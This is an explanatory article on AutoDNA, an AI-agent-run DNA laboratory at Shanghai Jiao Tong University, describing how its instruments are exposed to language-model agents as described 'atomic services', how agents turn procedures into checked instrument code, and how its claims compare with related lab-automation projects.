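# AutoDNA's standardized interface for controlling laboratory instruments

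## What AutoDNA is and why its instruments were hard to control together

AutoDNA is an automated molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan experiments and run them on more than 20 types of instrument. Each agent is a language model with a role and tools, and it acts in several steps towards a goal. A language model is a program trained on text that can read and write prose and code. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into a procedure, write and run the code that controls the instruments, and analyse the results. Robotic arms carry the samples between instruments.

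The laboratory performs the basic operations on DNA. Synthesis builds a strand with a chosen sequence of bases, the chemical units written as A, C, G and T. Transcription copies DNA into the related molecule RNA, amplification makes many copies of a strand, and sequencing reads the order of its bases. The team combined these operations into larger jobs, such as testing a sample for a virus, finding a cancer-related mutation in a clinical sample, and writing a sentence into DNA and reading it back.

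### The team and the two versions of the work

Computer scientists and DNA chemists built AutoDNA, which is also called Siyuan-1. Haibo Chen and Zhaoguo Wang lead the computer scientists, who work in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's IPADS laboratory, and Chunhai Fan and Fei Wang lead the chemists. According to *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the project drew on a DNA storage research centre at the university's Zhangjiang institute. This probably explains why DNA data storage became the project's showpiece.

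The team put a preprint of the work online in July 2025, before a journal had accepted it. *Nature* published the later version in November 2026. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, gives its title as "An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations". The China Science Daily reporter 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, dates it to 4 November, while the Vietnamese news report *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (VnExpress, 2026) dates it to 5 November, probably because of time zones.

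The preprint and the published version contain different figures, with some differing slightly and others substantially. For example, the long DNA storage run has about a fifth more operations in the published version. Any figure cited for AutoDNA therefore needs its version stated.

### The instruments

The virus test is a small job that shows what the machines have to do. It uses a commercial kit to detect African swine fever virus. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet NetEase Technology, gives the recipe from the published version. The system dissolves a freeze-dried powder in 42 microlitres of buffer (a microlitre is a millionth of a litre), then adds 5 microlitres of sample and 3 of an activating solution, which starts the reaction. It measures the mixture's fluorescence immediately, then runs five rounds of keeping the mixture at 39 °C for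 five minutes and measuring again.

So even this test needs something to measure out liquid, something to hold a temperature, something to read light, and some way to get the tube from one to the other. The main instruments in AutoDNA's DNA work are these:

- Pipettes draw up and release small, exact volumes of liquid through disposable tips.
- Robotic arms carry tubes between the other machines.
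- The thermal cycler holds tubes at programmed temperatures and moves between them on a schedule, which the common methods of amplification require.
- The heater keeps tubes at one steady temperature.
- The heater-shaker warms tubes and shakes them at the same time, so that the contents stay mixed.
- The magnetic rack pulls magnetic beads, with DNA attached to them, to the side of a tube. A pipette can then remove the liquid and leave the DNA behind.
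- The centrifuge spins tubes to drive their contents to the bottom.
- The fluorometer shines light on a sample and measures the glow that comes back, which indicates how much DNA is there or whether a reaction has taken place.
- The sequencer reads the order of bases in a strand.
- The refrigerator stores the finished DNA.

The preprint gives a count of more than 20 instruments, while reports of the published version give more than 20 *types* of instrument. These are different claims, since three identical heaters are three instruments but one type. The number of types matters more for control, because a second identical heater takes the same commands as the first.

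DNA synthesis requires the machines to work together more closely than the virus test does. AutoDNA builds DNA with an enzyme that adds one base to the end of a growing strand. A chemical block on the new base stops the enzyme from adding another. A wash clears the leftovers, another reagent removes the block, and the cycle repeats for every base in the strand. In the preprint, each cycle uses a pipette, a robotic arm, a heater-shaker and a magnetic rack.

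### Drivers, programming interfaces and why the commands differ

A programming interface is the set of commands that a device or program accepts from other programs, including the exact form of each command and reply. A driver is software that translates between general instructions and one particular device. A heater's driver turns "heat to 39 °C" into signals that the heater's electronics accept, and turns the heater's reply into a form that other software can use. Similarly, a word processor can print on almost any printer without containing code for it, because the operating system and the printer's driver do the translating.

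Most laboratory instruments lack such a common arrangement. Suppose a laboratory owns two heaters from different makers (the details are invented, but such differences are typical). The first takes text commands over a cable and counts in tenths of a degree, so 39 °C is sent as 390. The second is controlled through a library for the Python programming language and expects 39. The first replies as soon as it receives the command, so the control program has to keep checking the temperature, while the second replies only once the block is warm. A program written for the second heater will not work with the first. If somebody adapts it but forgets to convert the units, the first heater will treat 39 as 3.9 °C and report no error, and the reaction will fail for no visible reason.

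Instrument makers have little reason to agree on commands. Each company designs its control software around its own electronics, often for a person working at the machine's panel or in the maker's own program. The machines also do different things. A fluorometer returns a number, while a centrifuge has a lid, a speed and a rotor that needs a balanced load. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, wrote a commentary alongside the *Nature* article. According to 网易科技, he points out that makers' different programming interfaces make it hard to move an automated procedure from one laboratory to another.

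Uniform commands would solve only part of the problem. A heater's driver does not track whether the arm has put a tube in the heater. If the thermal cycler's lid is shut when the arm arrives, the experiment fails, even though both machines may be working as their makers intended. Timing also matters because an enzyme keeps working while a tube waits in a queue. In the virus test, a late first reading would spoil the baseline for the next five. 江 lists real-time execution, a stable environment and precise handling among the strict demands of biomolecular experiments. AutoDNA's hardware positions things to within micrometres and handles liquid by the microlitre.

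Laboratories have long dealt with this by having an engineer learn each machine's interface and write a control program for one workflow. The program runs well until someone changes the workflow or replaces a machine. This approach fails when agents write a new workflow for each user request. The agents could in principle write commands for every machine directly, but according to 网易科技, making them handle the low-level details of each device would make the system harder to build and later extend.

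To address this, the team used hardware abstraction, a software layer that presents what an instrument does and hides how it is driven. The team calls the smallest functions in this layer, such as setting a temperature, atomic services. Operating systems have long used the same idea to let programs save files without handling the details of the disk. Unusually, AutoDNA's layer is built for a language model to use, so each function comes with a description in plain language.

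### The agents and the order in which they work

Three agents in the preprint work most directly with the instruments. The Experiment Planner Agent turns the user's request into an experimental procedure, first breaking large requests into subtasks. The Program Developer Agent describes the instruments as atomic services and writes the control code for the procedure. The Hardware Executor and Validator Agent schedules that code, runs it on the instruments and reports the results. Other agents search the scientific literature, track the reagents (the chemicals and enzymes an experiment uses up) and propose hypotheses about how to improve a result.

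A new experiment begins with the literature search and a check of the reagents. The Experiment Planner Agent then writes the procedure, the Program Developer Agent turns it into code, and the Hardware Executor and Validator Agent carries it out. Later agents also send information back to earlier ones. For example, if the code calls for a machine that another experiment is using, the executor reports the problem and the developer revises the program.

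Some requests skip part of the sequence. After the agents produced the procedure for enzymatic synthesis, the team archived it in the system's knowledge base, so the system could retrieve it for later requests and go straight to execution. Some subtasks involve no instruments. In the DNA storage work, the Experiment Planner Agent converted the text into DNA sequences and, at the end, converted the sequences back into text.

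If the aim is to improve an experiment, the results go to the agent that proposes hypotheses, and the process repeats. The team's main example is synthesis, where the agents had to raise the yield while keeping the reaction time down. In the preprint, they tried changes including a different washing buffer, a detergent, more cobalt chloride, higher concentrations of enzyme and bases, and a shorter incubation. They reached an average stepwise yield of 97.7 per cent, which is the share of strands that gained the right base in each synthesis cycle. Because losses compound, about 83 per cent of strands were complete after eight cycles. 网易科技 gives 97.8 per cent for the published version, in line with published results that human experts had optimised.

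In this loop, the next version of the synthesis might need another wash or a different incubation. A fixed control program could only repeat one version, so the interface has to let the agents write such changes into working instrument code without an engineer.

In reports on the published version, one agent directs the others. 网易科技 describes a central Planner agent that selects and schedules the other agents as the task requires. VnExpress says a central AI assigns tasks and decides the next step from the results. This agent may be the preprint's Experiment Planner Agent with a broader role, or the team may have split that agent's job between two agents, since 网易科技 lists procedure design as a separate role. VnExpress also reports that the system uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model.

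### "Add-on" and "AI-native" laboratories

The team calls AutoDNA an "AI-native" laboratory, in contrast to the "add-on" design (外挂式, literally "externally attached") that it attributes to earlier work. In an add-on laboratory, experts configure the instruments, fix the experimental workflow and set the rules for optimising it, then attach AI to particular stages, such as searching the literature, drafting a plan or analysing data. Chen told reporters that many current systems still need experts to configure the equipment and that AI mainly handles part of the process, according to VnExpress.

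The team uses "AI-native" to mean a laboratory designed around the agents from the beginning, with the models, experiments and instruments planned together. It matches each part of the design to a difficulty. The group of agents handles complicated workflows, and atomic services handle the variety of instruments. Precise hardware and a system that checks programs, tracks each instrument's state and assigns machines to experiments together meet the demands of timing and accuracy.

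The division of laboratories into two kinds is the team's own framing, and the press has mostly repeated it. IT之家 and 江 argue against add-on systems in almost the same words, which suggests that both worked from one press text and should not count as two independent judgements. Milad Abolhasani, an outside chemical engineer in Raleigh, North Carolina, told reporters that AutoDNA was notable for its degree of automation and for how easily it integrates different kinds of equipment. The second point concerns the interface directly and does not depend on the division into two kinds.

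AutoDNA also differs less from add-on laboratories than the labels suggest. The team criticizes add-on laboratories partly because experts configure the instruments, but people built and configured AutoDNA too. Turner notes this, and adds that people prepared the reagents, replenished supplies and stepped in after a few equipment failures. AutoDNA's agents took over the work that recurs with every new experiment: choosing the procedure, writing the instrument code and deciding what to change next. People still had to install each machine, connect it and make sure that the robotic arms could reach it.

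## Atomic services: how each instrument is described to the AI

An atomic service pairs a function that a program can call to operate an instrument with a plain-language description of what the function does. A language model can use the description to work out when to call the function and what values to give it. In the July 2025 preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues represent each service as a Python object (a bundle of data and functions under one name) that contains natural-language descriptions. 江 reports the same pairing in the published version, where a plain-language description and a uniform code interface together cover what each device can do and how to call it.

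### The thermal cycler and the pipette

In the preprint's example, Wu and colleagues reduce the thermal cycler to two services: `set_temp` regulates the temperature and `start` begins the reaction. Their code for a nucleic acid test calls `thermal_cycler.set_temp(39)` and `thermal_cycler.start(5)`, which together hold the tubes at 39 °C for five minutes.

The preprint prints calls like these but not the definitions behind them. The following sketch is an invented illustration of the form, not the team's code:

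```python
class ThermalCycler:
    """Holds closed tubes at a chosen temperature.
    Put the tubes in the block before calling start."""

    def set_temp(self, celsius):
        """Set the block temperature, in degrees Celsius.
        Returns once the block has reached it."""
        self.driver.send_target(celsius)

    def start(self, minutes):
        """Hold the set temperature for this many minutes.
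        Returns when the time is up."""
        self.driver.run(minutes)
```

The text in triple quotation marks is the description. Python stores it with the function, so other software can give the model both the function's name and its description. The last line of each function passes the command to the thermal cycler's driver. A model writing an experiment needs only the name, the description and the values in brackets.

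Even functions this simple need careful descriptions. The call `set_temp(39)` contains no unit, so the description has to supply one. The need to wait is easier to miss. In the team's printed code, the robotic arm's next move comes right after `start(5)`. Either `start` pauses the program for the five minutes or another part of the system adds the wait, since otherwise the arm would collect the tubes almost immediately.

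Real instruments differ on this point, like the two heaters in the earlier example, according to *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan proposal for a common way to program laboratories. The paper also cites an incubator manual that recommends letting the temperature stabilise for at least two hours after the display reaches its target. "Incubate for 24 hours" can therefore mean 24 hours from the command or from the moment the chamber is stable.

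The pipette has two services in the published version, `transfer` and `mix`, according to 网易科技. The preprint's code has `pipette.move` and `pipette.mix`, so the team probably renamed the first function. Moving liquid with a pipette normally means picking up a clean tip, lowering it into a tube, drawing up a set volume, releasing it into another tube and discarding the tip. `transfer` presumably handles all of these steps. According to the preprint, the Program Developer Agent only specifies which reagents to transfer. The Hardware Executor and Validator Agent later works out where the tubes are.

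An atomic service is the smallest operation an agent can call, though it may consist of many smaller machine operations. `set_temp` changes one setting, whereas `transfer` runs a sequence of movements.

"Atomic" has a stricter meaning in computing, where an atomic operation either finishes completely or has no effect. Wu and colleagues do not claim this property, and pipetting cannot have it, because a transfer that fails halfway leaves some of the liquid in the wrong place.

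### From the manual to the service

The Program Developer Agent reads each instrument's technical documents (manuals and user guides, according to 网易科技). It extracts the instrument's functions and writes each one as a service with a description. It then checks its code against the documents and corrects the errors it finds.

The extraction step involves choices, because a manual covers far more than an experiment needs. For example, Yang and colleagues note that thermal cyclers let a user set a ramp rate (how quickly the block changes temperature) as well as a temperature for each step. The preprint's `set_temp(39)` has no ramp rate. The machine's default may work for everything AutoDNA does, or the full service may have an optional setting that the example leaves out. If the services omit a setting, no program built from them can vary it, and the agents cannot discover that varying it would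 help.

Doing this work once for each instrument suits the way language models learn. Yang and colleagues compare each maker's programming library to a language with few surviving texts, since models have seen little code written for it and its conventions clash with those of other makers. For example, some centrifuge controllers take a speed in revolutions per minute, while others take the force on the sample as a multiple of gravity. The force grows with the radius of the rotor and the square of the speed, so 3,000 revolutions per minute gives about 800 times gravity in a rotor of 8 centimetres and about 1,600 in one of 16. A model that had to remember which convention applied would sometimes get it wrong. With a service, the agent determines the convention when it writes the description.

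In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), people did more of the work. To control an electrical measuring instrument and a motorised stage, the researchers identified the communication protocols themselves from the makers' documentation, then prompted ChatGPT repeatedly to write the control scripts. General-purpose software libraries already supported the measuring instrument, but the stage needed a more specialised protocol. The researchers stressed getting feedback early to verify that the generated code worked.

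Testing code on the instrument can catch errors that checking it against the manual cannot. By comparing code with the manual, an agent can find a misspelled command or a temperature outside the documented range. But if the manual is wrong or describes an older version of the instrument's software, the code will pass the check and fail on the machine. The preprint describes the check against documents but does not describe testing each new service on its instrument, although the team's experiments did use many of the services.

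### Drivers, programming interfaces, tool calls and protocols

An atomic service most closely resembles a driver. Unlike a driver, which only other software uses, an atomic service is read by a model. It also sits one level higher and, in the sketch above, calls the driver.

Atomic services differ less from an ordinary programming interface than the team's terminology suggests. A maker's interface also consists of named functions, and a good Python library comes with descriptions that a model can read. The difference is that AutoDNA's agent keeps only the functions that experiments need and describes a fluorometer in the same form as a centrifuge, whoever made them.

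Chatbot tools are also named functions with descriptions. The model requests one function, the surrounding software runs it, and the model receives the result before choosing the next. AutoDNA's Program Developer Agent instead writes a whole program of service calls, which the executor then runs. The instruments do not have to wait for the model between steps, which is useful when an enzyme is already working in the tube. However, the model cannot respond to an odd reading halfway through unless the program pauses and passes the reading back.

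A written protocol describes the experiment without specifying the instruments. For example, "incubate at 39 °C for five minutes" could be done with a thermal cycler, a heater or a warm water bath. In the preprint's nucleic acid test, this step uses four services. The arm caps the tube and moves it to the thermal cycler, which then receives a temperature and a time.

### How finely to divide an instrument's functions

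If the services are too small, the model has to handle the details that hardware abstraction was meant to hide. In an example from a battery laboratory, Yang and colleagues show code that turns a valve to position 5 by sending the characters `G005` and a carriage return over a serial cable. The code for a pump sends raw bytes that can't be understood without the manufacturer's documentation. They replace the valve command with `valve.set` and the destination 5. A person or a model can notice a wrong number there much more easily than in a string of bytes.

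Services can also be too large, which limits what the agents can change. Suppose AutoDNA had a single service that added one base to a DNA strand, with the washing and incubation fixed inside it. Programs would be short and hard to get wrong. But the agents varied washing and incubation, among other steps, to improve the synthesis, so an engineer would have had to rewrite the service each time. The optimisation result is therefore some evidence that the team's services are small enough for the chemistry they attempted.

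The thermal cycler is a less clear case. A common amplification method cycles through three temperatures about 30 times. With only `set_temp` and `start`, a program needs two calls for each period at a temperature, or about 180 calls. A service that accepted the whole temperature schedule would need one call, and the machine's electronics would handle the timing. That seems the better design. AutoDNA may already have such a service, since the preprint gives the thermal cycler only as an example and does not list every function.

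Wu and colleagues count every call of an atomic service as one hardware step, so replacing those 180 calls with one would remove 179 steps without changing what happened to the DNA. The preprint's total of 9,365 steps for the DNA storage run therefore depends partly on how finely the team divided the functions, and comparing it with another laboratory's total would mean little.

A program may need to check on a long operation or stop it. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes an interface for electron microscopes with four functions for a long analysis: start it, check its status, fetch the result and stop it. Wu and colleagues name no status or stop service for the thermal cycler, but the executor tracks the status of instruments, so it must get that information somehow.

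The microscope interface also combines services of different sizes. It has 30 small functions and six larger "skills", which are written procedures that guide the model through the small functions in order for common jobs such as aligning the beam. dos Reis and Dravid argue that a model uses more text and makes more mistakes when it has to work out the same procedure in every session. Their tests on a simulated microscope give this slight support. A small open model, qwen2.5, failed up to three of 15 tests by putting steps in the wrong order, though it passed all 15 in another run. AutoDNA uses a far stronger model, so small services are probably less risky there.

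Agents can also build the larger units themselves. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a common format for controlling devices in its *Model Hardware Standard research preview*. The format's driver uses basic commands such as "read", to get a temperature, and "write", to set a new one. In one trial, Anthropic's model Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the effect through a camera until it had worked out how the beam moved. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. AutoDNA's archive of the synthesis procedure serves a similar purpose. Letting agents build these units seems better than writing large services in advance, because the agents can still open a saved procedure and change it.

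### Missing limits, changing conditions and unforeseen faults

A description drawn from a manual leaves out whatever the manual leaves out. Suppose a heater damages a certain type of tube above 80 °C, but the manual gives only the heater's own maximum of 100 °C. The agent writes a service that accepts 95 °C, checks it against the manual and finds no error. Repeating the check will not help, because the manual does not include the tube's limit.

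Where someone does know the limit, software can enforce it. The interface that dos Reis and Dravid built sets a permitted range for each value in every function. When they told a model to tilt the microscope's stage to 95 degrees, the model made the request, but the software rejected it because the limit was 80, and the command never reached the simulated microscope. A plain-language warning gives weaker protection because a model can overlook it. Wu and colleagues do not explain whether their services enforce limits or only describe them. In the published version, a simulation checks instrument settings before a run, according to 网易科技, but this also requires someone to have supplied the limits.

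A missing limit matters more for some machines than for others. Yang and colleagues point out that many centrifuges physically cannot run with the lid open, whatever command they receive. Other instruments only raise an alarm, and the controlling software has to stop them. Manuals rarely make clear which kind of protection an instrument has, so an agent that works only from documents may assume a safeguard that does not exist.

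Anthropic asks the user for facts that are not in the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm. Its format has places for these facts, and users can type them in or have an agent interview them about their equipment. This depends on people knowing what to mention, but it captures knowledge that was never in a manual.

Other conditions change from minute to minute, so a fixed description can't include them. A service can include the instruction "put the tubes in the block first", but whether the tubes are in the block depends on what the robotic arm has just done. The safety of a centrifuge run depends on what is in the tubes and whether the rotor is sealed. Yang and colleagues propose a central record of the laboratory's state, which software checks before each action. A request to heat to 80 °C goes ahead only if the heater is free, the temperature is within its safe range and its calibration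 is valid. AutoDNA divides this job between the simulation check, which tracks where the labware is, and the executor, which tracks the instruments. The atomic service only has to state its conditions clearly enough for them to test.

上海科技's *AI4S走进真实实验室，上海打通自主实验关键一环* (2026) describes such a test in another Shanghai project. Two organisations connected AI agents to a liquid chromatograph, which separates and measures the chemicals in a sample. The agents' software stopped sending commands whenever the instrument was in an abnormal state or a condition was not met. Engineers pointed a camera at the machine so that colleagues elsewhere could see what had gone wrong, then adjusted the conditions on both sides.

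Some faults are harder because they occur even when every command succeeds. In AutoDNA's DNA synthesis, 2.35 per cent of the errors and correct additions that the team measured were deletions, where a strand missed a base. Wu and colleagues suspect that the magnetic beads holding the DNA had clumped together. This could have happened even if the pipette, heater-shaker and magnetic rack all did exactly what their services describe. The agents did not solve the problem, and the team left it for future work.

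Anthropic reports a similar case from the biotechnology company Genentech. Protein samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude took for software bugs until the researchers explained that the cause was physical. Once somebody has seen this problem, a description could include a warning about foam. To identify it the first time, the system needs other evidence, such as a camera image or a control sample, and an agent or a person able to interpret it.

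### Did the team eliminate manual instrument modelling?

Wu and colleagues write that their design works by "eliminating manual instrument modeling or control code development". This is largely compatible with Turner's point that people built and configured the laboratory, because the two statements mostly concern different work. Modelling an instrument means writing down, in a form software can use, which functions it has and what values they take. An agent can do much of that from documents. Configuring mostly means physically setting up the machines, and Wu and colleagues do not suggest that agents did any of it.

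The two kinds of work overlap for the robotic arm. To move a tube from a rack to the thermal cycler, a program needs the locations of both in the room. Manufacturers' manuals don't contain these locations, so somebody had to measure them or set up a system that could. The preprint also mentions a function called `capTubeGroup`, which makes the arm close the lids of tubes. Manuals for robotic arms normally cover joints, positions and grips, so this function probably came from someone who knew the laboratory's tubes and racks, either an engineer or an agent with an engineer's instructions.

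The preprint offers little evidence on how much of the services the agent wrote and how much people wrote. Wu and colleagues do not report the number of services, the share that initially contained errors, the time each instrument took, or whether a person reviewed the descriptions. Their comparison of code written with and without the hardware abstraction supports the claim that the services are useful, but the result would have been the same if engineers had written every service by hand. A simple, direct test would be to give the agent the manual for an unfamiliar instrument, have it write the services, and count the corrections people have to make before the instrument works.

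Other projects suggest that people still have to do some of the work, though less than before. According to Anthropic, connecting a laboratory's hardware usually takes weeks or months, and its format reduces this to hours or minutes. 上海科技 reports that in the chromatograph project, engineers from both organisations needed two weeks to connect the chromatograph and an infrared spectrometer, even though one organisation already had an operating system for instruments. They expect each further type of machine to need its own adaptation. For example, a spectrometer finishes in under half a minute, but a chromatograph often takes more than ten minutes, so the agent has to keep checking whether it is done.

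AutoDNA's agent quite plausibly drafted the services from manuals, since current language models read technical documents and write short Python functions well. The preprint does not provide the evidence needed to support the stronger claim that no person had to model any instrument by hand.

### How a call reaches the machine

When a program calls `set_temp(39)`, other code must translate the call into a command that the particular maker's thermal cycler accepts. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues do not explain whether the agent wrote this code too, or whether it came from engineers or the instrument makers. 江 mentions that the platform includes a control terminal running on OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system, but does not describe its role in passing commands to the instruments.

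This lower part can be the harder one. Dos Reis and Dravid report that most microscope makers' programming interfaces load only inside the maker's own program, so outside software cannot call them directly. They solve this with a small add-on that runs inside the maker's program and exchanges messages with outside software. Anthropic's format does not work with instruments that have no programming interface, and Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) reports that the company is working with manufacturers to build the necessary interface into new products.

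AutoDNA's team may have chosen instruments that were easy to control from outside, or may have spent months on connections that the preprint does not mention. Which of these is true matters to anyone who wants to copy the design with machines they already own. An agent can write a good description of a centrifuge from its manual, but the service can't control a centrifuge that only responds to the buttons on its front panel.

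## From a written procedure to checked instrument code

Wu and colleagues' fullest example of code generation is a nucleic acid test, a short experiment that looks for a particular DNA sequence in a sample. The written procedure has three steps, and the preprint lists the ten calls to atomic services that carried them out, so readers can follow the experiment from the user's request to the result.

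### The request and the procedure

The test uses recombinase polymerase amplification, or RPA, which copies DNA at one steady temperature. RPA uses enzymes to separate the two strands of the DNA, whereas methods that cycle between temperatures separate them by heating the DNA to about 95 °C. A recombinase helps primers, short pieces of DNA matching the ends of the target, slip between the strands and pair with them. Other proteins keep the displaced strand from closing up again, and a polymerase extends the primers into full copies. This repeats while the tube stays warm. If the target is present, copies build up within minutes and the fluorescence rises with them.

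In the preprint, the user asked for an RPA-based test that recorded fluorescence every five minutes and treated any sample above 3,000 units as positive. The Experiment Planner Agent skipped the literature search because RPA is simple. It wrote three steps: mix the reagents, incubate them and read the fluorescence.

The request contains a fair amount of expertise, even though the team presents this as a service for non-experts. The user named the method and supplied the threshold of 3,000 fluorescence units. Those units depend on the instrument and its settings, so only someone who had used this fluorometer, or one like it, would know that the threshold was sensible.

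### From three steps to ten calls

The Program Developer Agent then turned the three steps into calls. The table is based on the code as printed in the preprint, where dots replace most of the values in brackets.

| Step in the procedure | Calls | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | `pipette.move` (twice), `pipette.mix` | The pipette puts the liquids into the tube and mixes them |
| Incubate (loading) | `robot.cap_tube`, `robot.move_tube` | The arm closes the tube and carries it to the thermal cycler |
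| Incubate (heating) | `thermal_cycler.set_temp(39)`, `thermal_cycler.start(5)` | The thermal cycler holds the tube at 39 °C for five minutes |
| Read fluorescence | `robot.move_tube`, `fluorometer.start` | The arm carries the tube to the fluorometer, which measures the glow |
| Next round | `robot.move_tube` | The arm takes the tube out of the fluorometer, presumably back to the thermal cycler |

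Most of the added calls are for the robotic arm. The written procedure has no steps for moving a tube, because a person reading "incubate" and then "read fluorescence" would know to carry it to the next machine. The agent had to work out where the tube was after each step and where it had to be for the next one.

The code also departs slightly from the request. The user wanted a reading every five minutes, but the thermal cycler holds the tube for five minutes and the arm then needs time to carry it to the fluorometer and back. If that takes a minute, the fifth reading comes at nearly half an hour instead of 25 minutes. The delay hardly matters for a positive or negative result, but it would matter to someone comparing how fast the signal rises in two samples. The published version avoids the ambiguity because its procedure, as given by 网易科技, specifies five minutes of incubation followed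 by a measurement.

One of the calls closes the tube, although neither the request nor the three-step procedure mentions a lid. An open tube at 39 °C loses water, and at volumes of a few dozen microlitres this changes the concentration of everything in it. Wu and colleagues take the call as a sign that the language model had learned that RPA needs a closed tube. That is plausible, since the point is common knowledge in molecular biology and the model's training text must have included many such procedures. But the agent was also given descriptions of the instruments, and if the thermal cycler's description said to load only closed tubes, the agent was following an instruction. The preprint does not include the descriptions, so either explanation could be right. Either way, the agent could close the tube only because the interface gave it a function for closing lids.

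In the second, the agent's first draft left out a reagent transfer, so the thermal cycler and fluorometer would have run on empty wells. The agent found the mistake by comparing its code with the descriptions of how the instruments operate, and added the missing call.

This mistake would have been easy to overlook in the results. An empty well gives off almost no fluorescence, so its reading would fall below 3,000 and the system would report the sample as negative. In a virus test, it would do this even if the sample was infected. No machine would raise an alarm, because a fluorometer can measure an empty well without any error.

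### The comparison with and without the hardware abstraction

Wu and colleagues also had the agent write the program without the hardware abstraction. It produced three lines of pseudocode, `equipment.mix`, `equipment.incubate` and `equipment.read_fluorescence`, which only repeat the three steps of the procedure. No machine can run them, because the laboratory has no device called "equipment". With the abstraction, the same agent wrote the code in the table, and the instruments ran it.

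The result is not surprising, because a model cannot infer that a heating function is called `set_temp` or that the laboratory has an arm that can close lids. Any accurate list of the available functions would probably have moved the agent from pseudocode to something closer to working code. The comparison therefore shows that the agent needs a description of what the instruments can do, but not that atomic services provide it better than the alternatives.

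The obvious alternative to atomic services is to give the agent each maker's programming library and manual and let it write the commands directly. The preprint does not report whether the agent had the manuals in the run without the abstraction, though judging from the pseudocode, it appears not to have used them. Comparing atomic services with the makers' libraries, using the same model and requests, would test the design much more directly. There are reasons to expect atomic services to do better, including the inconsistent units and waiting behaviour described earlier, but the preprint does not measure the difference.

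It also reports no success rate. The comparison is one illustrated case, with one request and one program on each side, so readers can't tell whether the agent would write a working program for 95 requests out of 100 or for 60. The one program shown had a serious mistake in its first draft, which suggests that such mistakes are not very rare, though the team may have picked this case because it showed a correction.

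### Agreement with the manual test

The team ran the program on eight samples and had people test the same eight by hand. With both methods, fluorescence rose above 3,000 units in the positive samples (1, 2, 4, 5 and 6) but not in samples 3, 7 and 8. Wu and colleagues describe the two sets of values as statistically equivalent, but they don't name a statistical test or say how large a difference they would have accepted.

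The correct results on five positives and three negatives are good evidence that the program worked as intended. If the pipette had delivered badly wrong volumes, the thermal cycler had missed its temperature, or the arm had brought the wrong tube to the fluorometer, at least one result would probably have been different.

However, eight samples are too few to establish how accurate the test is. An automated method that disagreed with the manual one on 30 per cent of samples would be useless for diagnosis, but would still agree on all eight about 6 per cent of the time. The experiment provides even less evidence about the interface, because all eight samples went through the same generated program.

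The published version repeats the comparison with the commercial swine fever kit, and the manual controls followed the same procedure as the machines, according to 网易科技. Using a commercial kit makes the test easier for other laboratories to reproduce, but it also makes the chemistry less difficult, since the manufacturer has already chosen the reagents and their proportions. In both versions, the agents only had to compare a number with a threshold at the end. Other experiments were harder to interpret, and Turner points out that the published article's methods section describes people interpreting some of the results.

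### Running the code in simulation first

In the preprint, the agent found the missing transfer by rereading its own code. The published version has a simulation check, which runs the generated code in software before any instrument moves. According to 网易科技, which takes its description from James Zou's commentary in *Nature*, the simulation tracks the volume of liquid in each container and checks labware positions and instrument settings. In one experiment, it found that the code would have tried to read the fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument.

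A simulation of this kind replaces each real instrument with a software stand-in that accepts the same calls. The following sketch is an invented illustration, not the team's code:

```python
class SimulatedFluorometer:
    def start(self):
        if self.tube is None:
            raise CheckFailed("No tube in the fluorometer")
        if self.tube.volume == 0:
            raise CheckFailed("The tube is empty")
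        return 0    # placeholder: there is no light to measure
```

When the program calls `robot.move_tube`, the simulated arm records that the tube is now in the fluorometer. When it calls `pipette.move`, the simulated pipette subtracts the volume from one tube and adds it to another. If the program then calls `fluorometer.start` too early, the first condition stops the run with an error, and the agent can use the error message to correct the code. The second condition would have detected the preprint's missing transfer.

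Tracking volumes also catches errors that are hard to spot by reading the code. Suppose a program takes 5 microlitres from a source tube for each of eight reactions, but the tube holds only 30. Each line is correct on its own, but the simulated tube runs out at the seventh reaction, revealing the error before anyone wastes a sample.

Such a check is more dependable than having a model review its own work, because a written condition gives the same answer every time, while a model may detect an empty tube once and miss it the next time. Since the interface is uniform, the program doesn't have to change when real instruments replace the simulated ones. Zou considers this kind of simulated laboratory, or digital twin, a valuable way for agents to test and improve plans before an expensive experiment.

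The check depends on an accurate description of the laboratory. If somebody has put a rack in the wrong position, the simulation still treats it as correctly placed and finds no error. A real pipette also cannot reach the last of the liquid in a tube. If the simulation ignores this, it will approve a program that uses the last microlitre, and the real pipette will draw up air. The simulated fluorometer above returns zero because it does not model chemistry. The simulation can confirm that there is liquid in the tube, but not that the enzyme in the liquid still works. It also does not assess whether anyone should run the experiment at all, which requires separate screening.

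网易科技 describes one mistake that the simulation caught, but does not report how many programs the simulation stopped or how many faulty ones got through and failed on the instruments.

### What counts as a pass in ProtoPilot

Another Shanghai project, ProtoPilot, did measure how often its code passed. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* as a group of agents that turns a request into a detailed laboratory procedure and then into code for liquid-handling robots. They tested the code for the Opentrons OT-2, a widely used pipetting robot, on 34 tasks. ProtoPilot passed 30 (88.2 per cent), while OpenTrons-AI, a tool built specifically for that robot, passed 11 (32.4 per cent). With so few tasks, each percentage could be off by ten points or more, but the gap is too large to be luck.

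No robot had to move for a program to pass. It had to get through three checks in software:

1. The code is valid Python. A missing bracket is enough to fail.
2. The values in the code match the written procedure for the device, so a step that calls for 5 microlitres cannot become 50.
3. The robot maker's software accepts the program for export. This rules out two pieces of labware in the same slot, volumes outside the pipette's range and labware that does not fit the robot.

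The pass rate therefore measures nearly the same thing that AutoDNA's simulation check tests for, not the share of experiments that worked.

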